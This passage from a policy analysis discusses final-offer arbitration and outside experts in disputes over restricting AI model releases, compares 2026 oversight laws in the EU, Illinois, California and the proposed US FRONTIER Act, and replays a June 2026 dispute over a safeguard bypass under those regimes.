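Caution also weakens a party's position. Suppose each extra week of restriction hurts a developer 22% more than the week before, perhaps because it is running out of cash. In the same model, the developer raises its offer to about 4.5 weeks and the regulator asks for 8.6. The arbitrator picks the developer's offer 61% of the time, but the average restriction is slightly longer, at 6.1 weeks. So a start-up that wins most of its cases may still get a worse deal than a rich competitor that wins half.

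*Learning in Equilibrium Models of Arbitration* (Gibbons 1988) studies an arbitrator who doesn't know the facts and tries to infer them from the offers of two parties who do. In final-offer arbitration an exaggerated offer may lose, so a moderate offer from a developer can be a sign that it knows its case is weak. Exaggeration carries no such risk in conventional arbitration, so the offers are harder to trust, but the arbitrator can impose the right answer once it has worked it out. Gibbons analyses both procedures in one framework and finds that in each the arbitrator ends up behaving as earlier researchers had assumed.

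The final-offer rule is less useful when the arbitrator is an expert who examines the model, because the expert has less need to learn from the offers but must still choose one of them. With offers of 3.5 and 8.5 weeks, an arbitrator who is sure that 6 weeks is right has to impose a length that is off by 2.5 weeks. The average error in the example is about 1.3 weeks. *Final-Offer Arbitration Under Incomplete Information*, which considers parties who each have private evidence, likewise concludes that the results reflect the merits of the case only crudely, though the procedure should be cheaper than one that tries to extract all the information.

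Final-offer arbitration seems suitable for setting the length of a restriction once everyone agrees that the model can eventually be released. It is dangerous for deciding whether to release the model at all, because an arbitrator who found that the model could never be safe would still have to choose one of the two sides' offers, such as 3.5 or 8.5 weeks.

### Why a binding expert conflicts with public duty

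A bad award in a wage dispute mostly hurts the employer or the union, while one in a release dispute would mostly harm people who took no part in the arbitration. The regulator is supposed to act for those people, and they can hold it to account through elections or the courts. An outside expert usually has no such duty to the public and isn't accountable to it in these ways.

Courts have also limited how much public power a government may hand over. In 1936 the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. In the 1958 *Meroni* case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an institution could delegate clearly defined executive powers to an outside body but not wide discretion over policy. Determining what a model did in a test looks more like a clearly defined executive power than deciding whether the model's benefits justify its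 dangers does.

Another reason not to make the expert's decision final is that new evidence can appear the next day, and a regulator that learns of an attack in progress can't wait for the next arbitration.

A regulator could bind itself more narrowly. It could promise to accept the expert's answer to a factual question, such as whether rival models can find the same vulnerabilities, but still make the decision about release itself. Or it could promise to follow the expert's finding unless, within a week, it publishes its reasons for not doing so. An official with a good reason could still depart from the finding, but ignoring it out of habit or fear would become embarrassing. With either promise, developers would also know in advance what a clean report was likely to get them.

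### Laws and proposals in 2026

None of the main schemes lets an outside expert decide on a release.

The European Union's AI Act gives experts an advisory role but gives strong powers to the body they advise. The European Commission selects a scientific panel of experts who are independent of AI developers (Article 68). The panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete EU-wide risk (Article 90). The AI Office can then evaluate the model, and the Commission can appoint outside experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to do this (Article 92). The Commission can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

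The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert, but it can respond by asking the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, or denies access to the model, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to fine developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2026.

Illinois has the first American law to require outside audits of AI developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year will have to hire an independent auditor annually (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028 (Wilson Sonsini). The auditor gets access to all necessary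 materials but has to follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules (DLA Piper, 2026).

The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer complies with the law's requirements for its safety framework, but the developer writes that framework, so a company could pass by carefully following a weak one. Carahsoft, a government technology supplier, lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and says the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit within 30 days. A bad audit could therefore embarrass a company and help the state's Attorney General build a case, but an annual check of paperwork and procedures is unlikely to settle an urgent dispute about one model.

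California chose a weaker approach. The text of its law, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any developer to undergo an independent assessment, although Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* presents it as a first-in-the-nation framework for such assessments. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The law gives these organizations no right of access, and they may take payment at market rates from the company they assess, provided that the payment doesn't depend on the result.

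If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit under California's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer that expects lawsuits may therefore buy an audit to show that it took care, or avoid one if it expects a bad result. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 9 September along with AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

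The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would require the largest developers to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't suppress an unfavourable report. The department could order an extra assessment whenever it needed one. A verifier that believed a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary wouldn't have to act on the referral.

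The verifier would judge whether a developer had reduced the risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A private organisation would therefore decide how much harm is acceptable.

The licensing rules would also affect what verifiers recommend. The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. A cautious verifier would therefore recommend more fixes than it thought necessary, to protect its licence. But it would also depend on the developer for work, which would give it a reason to recommend fewer. It would have little to fear from victims, who could sue it only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

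The bill does not deal with developers' fear that their disclosures will be used against them. It exempts the verifier's reports from freedom-of-information requests, but the Attorney General, who can sue developers, could see the unredacted reports and the material behind them. This would help catch developers that break the law, but it would also give developers a reason to tell the verifier no more than they had to.

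| | Who appoints the expert | Who pays | Access | Force of the finding | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission | The Commission | API, source code and other technical means | Advice to a body that can restrict a model | In force |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | All necessary materials | A published audit that may support enforcement | Signed; audits start in 2028 |
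| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Whoever wants an audit | The assessed company may pay | By agreement | Evidence in court | Signed; SB 813 criteria due by 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, from licensed verifiers | The developer, in practice | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Compulsory referral of imminent risks; the Secretary decides | In committee, with a rewrite under way |

Voluntary promises have less force than any of these. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and both signed a White House accord that provides for outside auditors. The accord is not legally enforceable. An evaluator inside a company could learn a great deal, but unless a law or contract provides otherwise, the company decides what to do about the findings.

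The FRONTIER Act may change considerably. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to committee on 23 July. As introduced, the bill would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in areas including outside audits, and Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the Illinois law as one target. On 19 November Trahan published an outline under which stricter state laws would survive, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January, so its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will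 control.

A separate bill would give officials more power without relying on a licensed verifier. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a proposal that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after an incident. Homeland Security would first consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.

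### The June dispute under the FRONTIER Act

Suppose the FRONTIER Act had been in force in June 2026 and Anthropic already had a licensed verifier. The verifier would have known the model and its safeguards before Amazon found the bypass. The Commerce Department could have ordered the verifier to examine the bypass at once, though the bill sets no deadline for such an examination.

To restrict Fable 5, the Commerce Secretary would have had to conclude, at least provisionally, that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill reserves that term for a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. That standard would have been hard to meet if the bypass exposed only minor, known vulnerabilities, as Anthropic claimed, but the government would have had a much better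 case if the bypass gave access to most of the capabilities of Mythos 5.

Anthropic's point that rival models could find the same vulnerabilities might have helped it less than one would expect. The bill excludes risks from information available elsewhere, but only if the other source is not a foundation model, and the rival models are foundation models. Anthropic could still have argued that such help was publicly available and therefore fell outside the definition of a catastrophic risk. The verifier could have established what each model could do, but a hearing officer or a court would have had to interpret the definition.

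The Secretary would also have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless he explained in writing why the risk was too urgent to wait. The bill sets no minimum time for this, so the government might have argued that 90 minutes was enough. But the order would have had to describe the source of the risk, the conditions for lifting the restrictions, and any fix that would remove the danger. Lutnick's letter of 12 June contained none of this. If the order had stated those conditions, the verifier could have tested whether Anthropic's new classifier met them.

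The formal procedure might not have been faster. A provisional order served on 12 June could have lasted until 27 July. Anthropic could have asked for a hearing immediately, but the department would have had until 12 July to rule. The company could also have asked the Secretary to lift the order, and he would have had 14 days to answer. The controls actually ended after 18 days. The bill's main advantage would have been better information during the talks, since both sides could have predicted how the verifier's findings would be judged at a hearing.

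At the hearing, the Secretary would have had to show that adequate evidence supported the order and give Anthropic all the information he had relied on. The bill makes no exception to this disclosure requirement for classified material, so the government would have had to reveal its suspicion about a China-linked group or argue its case without mentioning it. The hearing would not have been fully independent, though, because the Secretary could choose the hearing officer. Until a final order replaced a provisional one, Anthropic could have challenged the provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds.

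Under the bill, federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure, and such an order issued any other way would be unenforceable. The Commerce Department might have tried to avoid the procedure by saying that its export controls were about foreign access to the technology, not a catastrophe. A court would then have had to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the reason for the controls. The answer is not obvious, because officials cited both the bypass and "diversion risks".

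### The June dispute under EU law

If the Commission had already held its current powers and raised the same complaint about Fable 5 in Europe, it could have appointed experts to test the bypass and demanded access for them. These experts would have been more independent than CAISI was in June. Anthropic would have had a strong reason to cooperate, because refusing access could have led to a fine.

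The Commission could then have held what the Act calls a structured dialogue with Anthropic and made any commitments the company offered legally binding. Anthropic did make commitments in June, but under a worldwide licence requirement and without a public finding on the bypass. Under the European procedure, the experts could have told both sides how much the bypass exposed before the two sides discussed terms.

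That would have suited a dispute over a narrow bypass, where a few weeks of testing would have done little harm. It would have been less suitable if the government's fears were correct. The AI Office has to consult a board of national representatives before it evaluates a model, and for general-purpose models the Act has no equivalent of the FRONTIER Act's provisional order. The public would have had to rely on Anthropic to voluntarily restrict a dangerous model that was already online while the experts worked.
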